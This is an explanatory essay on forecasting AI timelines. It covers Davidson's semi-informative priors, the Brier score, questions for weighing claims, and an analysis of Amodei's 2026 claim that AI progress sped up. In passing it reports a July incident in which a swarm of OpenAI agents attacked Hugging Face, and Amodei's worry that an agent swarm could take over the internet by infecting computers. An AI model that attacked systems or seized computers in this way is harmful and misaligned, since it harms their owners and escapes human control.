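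Here 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial, n is the number of failures so far, and v, the number of "virtual successes", sets how slowly failures lower the estimate. The value of n depends on the year when serious effort began and on what counts as a trial. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

Setting N is the hardest part, and Davidson drew on several reference classes. One was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had tried to build. He listed eleven examples with a median completion time of 75 years, which his formula converts to a first-year chance of about 1 in 76. The list leaves out projects that never succeeded, so the true chance for such efforts is probably lower. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and called all these arguments fairly weak.

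With v set to 1 and 64 failed years between 1956 and 2020, the rule gives:

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1–2% |

Sixty-four failures cut Laplace's estimate to a thirty-third of its starting value, but they cut the central estimate by less than a fifth, because a long run of failures is surprising only if success had seemed likely. If the yearly chance had been 10%, the probability of 64 straight failures would have been about 0.1%. At 1/300 it would have been 81%, and at 1/1,000, 94%. The record is therefore strong evidence that AGI was never easy, but it barely helps to distinguish a yearly chance of 1/300 from one of 1/1,000.

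Davidson got higher figures when he counted effort instead of years. If a trial is a 1% rise in the computing power behind the largest AI system, a tenfold rise contains about 231 trials. He expected computing power to keep growing quickly, so there would be unusually many trials in the years before 2036. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 15% on this definition, compared with 8% when a trial is a 1% rise in the total years researchers have worked. Combining the versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

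Critics have focused on the inputs. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference to the result, so Davidson's method helps with the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky but does not settle it. A commenter on the article's LessWrong copy, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, doubted that a "first trial" at building AGI is definite enough to have a probability, and called the model useless. That seems too harsh, because Davidson's conclusion about failures holds for any low starting chance, although his 8% depends on the exact figure. Hanson, who reviewed the report before publication, opened *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that make readers search for them.

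A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, gives a reason to expect AGI soon. If the number of people who study AI timing doubles at regular intervals until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who studies it before then will live within one doubling period of AGI, so a randomly chosen one should expect it soon. But people in every earlier doubling period could have reasoned the same way, and they would have been wrong.

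The method's most important limitation, which Davidson lists himself, is that it ignores how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving. The 8% is a starting point, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of four would raise it to 26%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the method is useful mainly as a check on more detailed models, which may all share the same errors. It puts the method's central estimates between the 2030s and the middle of the century, which is hard to reconcile with Davidson's own figure of 20% by 2100.

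### Why "no change" is such a good forecast

People who expect little to change usually have good forecasting records, but Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* explains why those records can mislead us about AI. If a worldwide pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, the average wait for one is 50 years. Until one starts, a forecaster who says 0% every year will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%.

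The Brier score favors the 0% forecaster until a pandemic starts. After 49 years without one, the 0% forecaster has a perfect total of 0, and the 2% forecaster has 0.02. If a pandemic starts in year 50, the totals become 1.00 and 0.98. The better forecaster is then ahead, but by a margin too small to notice.

A skeptic who rejects every claim of a turning point in AI is like the 0% forecaster. Their long run of correct rejections is evidence that turning points are rare, which everyone already accepted, but not that they would recognise a real one. Sempere adds that good short-term forecasters may learn to assume that things change more slowly than people think, and then apply this assumption to long-term questions where it no longer works.

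He also suspects that AI forecasters often haven't thought of the correct hypothesis. Laplace's rule and the likelihood ratio can only shift belief among possibilities that someone has thought of. Most people who wrote about AI before 2018 had not considered that training a program to predict text would produce a system that could write software, and careful updating would not have led them to it. This is a reason to reserve some probability for surprises in either direction.

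### Seven questions for any such claim

A listener can't calculate a likelihood ratio for every statement about AI, but a few questions help to estimate whether it is close to 1:

1. Which metric has improved?
2. On what scale, such as points, percentages or doublings?
3. Over what window, and is it shorter than the metric's usual doubling time?
4. Compared with what earlier trend?
5. Who is making the claim, and what do they gain if people believe it?
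6. Would they have said the same in an ordinary year?
7. What did they, or anyone else, predict beforehand?

The order of the questions matters because without a metric, a scale, a window and a trend, nobody can check the claim, and its weight depends entirely on the speaker. The questions about motive and ordinary years then show how far to trust the speaker. A speaker with a strong motive may still be right, so a poor answer to question 5 is a reason to look for better evidence, not a refutation. A prediction made in advance prevents people from searching many charts and announcing whichever one happened to show a change in trend.

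### Amodei's statement of September 2026

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "since roughly this summer, AI has been advancing drastically faster". He said the change was "driven primarily by AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". This speedup was one of his two reasons for asking companies to slow down. The other was a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

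Amodei doesn't name a metric or a scale. "Advancing" could refer to test scores, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, or the pace of research inside AI companies, and "drastically" could mean 1.5 times as fast or ten times. He gives a window of only about three months, long enough for each leading company to release one or two major models, which is too few to distinguish a new trend from a good release. He also says "faster" without stating the earlier pace.

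In the same paragraph, Amodei links to two pages to support the idea that AI is starting to improve itself. The first, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, does argue that progress is accelerating, but it appeared in June, so it can't show that anything changed over the summer. The second is an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026), Pachocki wrote that OpenAI strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to self-improvement, which is a forecast. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published a figure that month, according to which its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. That figure measures how much the company uses AI, and much of the work could add little to progress.

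Amodei had a financial interest in being believed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share sale. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) cites a report that it was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. Investors may well pay more for a company whose product is improving drastically faster. Gary Marcus had called Anthropic's June suggestion of a slowdown a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" ahead of the share sale, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

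There is also some evidence that Amodei meant it. Infobae notes that his diagnosis closely matched that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and so had less reason to promote the company. But the two men had seen much of the same evidence at Anthropic, so they aren't independent witnesses. In late November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which costs more than publishing an essay. The cost to shareholders is unclear, though. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that the company's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

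Amodei has also described AI as fast in ordinary times. He told the Senate in 2023 that its speed was the most important thing to understand about it. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was "advancing at a lightning pace", and that November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "now everything is happening faster". The September sentence is more informative because it gives a date for the change, and he could have kept calling progress fast without saying that it had sped up. Suppose there was a 90% chance he would write that sentence if progress had accelerated and a 45% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio would be 2, so a reader who had put the chance of acceleration at 20% should raise it to 33%.

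METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is much stronger evidence and supports the direction of Amodei's claim. But a listener shouldn't simply multiply the two ratios, because METR studied the same company's data and interviewed its staff. METR also dated the start of the faster period to October 2025, so it is still unclear whether anything changed in the summer of 2026. One company's record also doesn't show that the whole industry sped up as much.

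The passage doesn't mention any earlier prediction of a speed-up that summer. The closest substitute is the AI Futures Project's forecast of AI's effect on research, which METR's findings exceeded. Amodei himself made one dated forecast. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely. Because he forecast only what such a swarm could do, the absence of a takeover by then would not prove him wrong.
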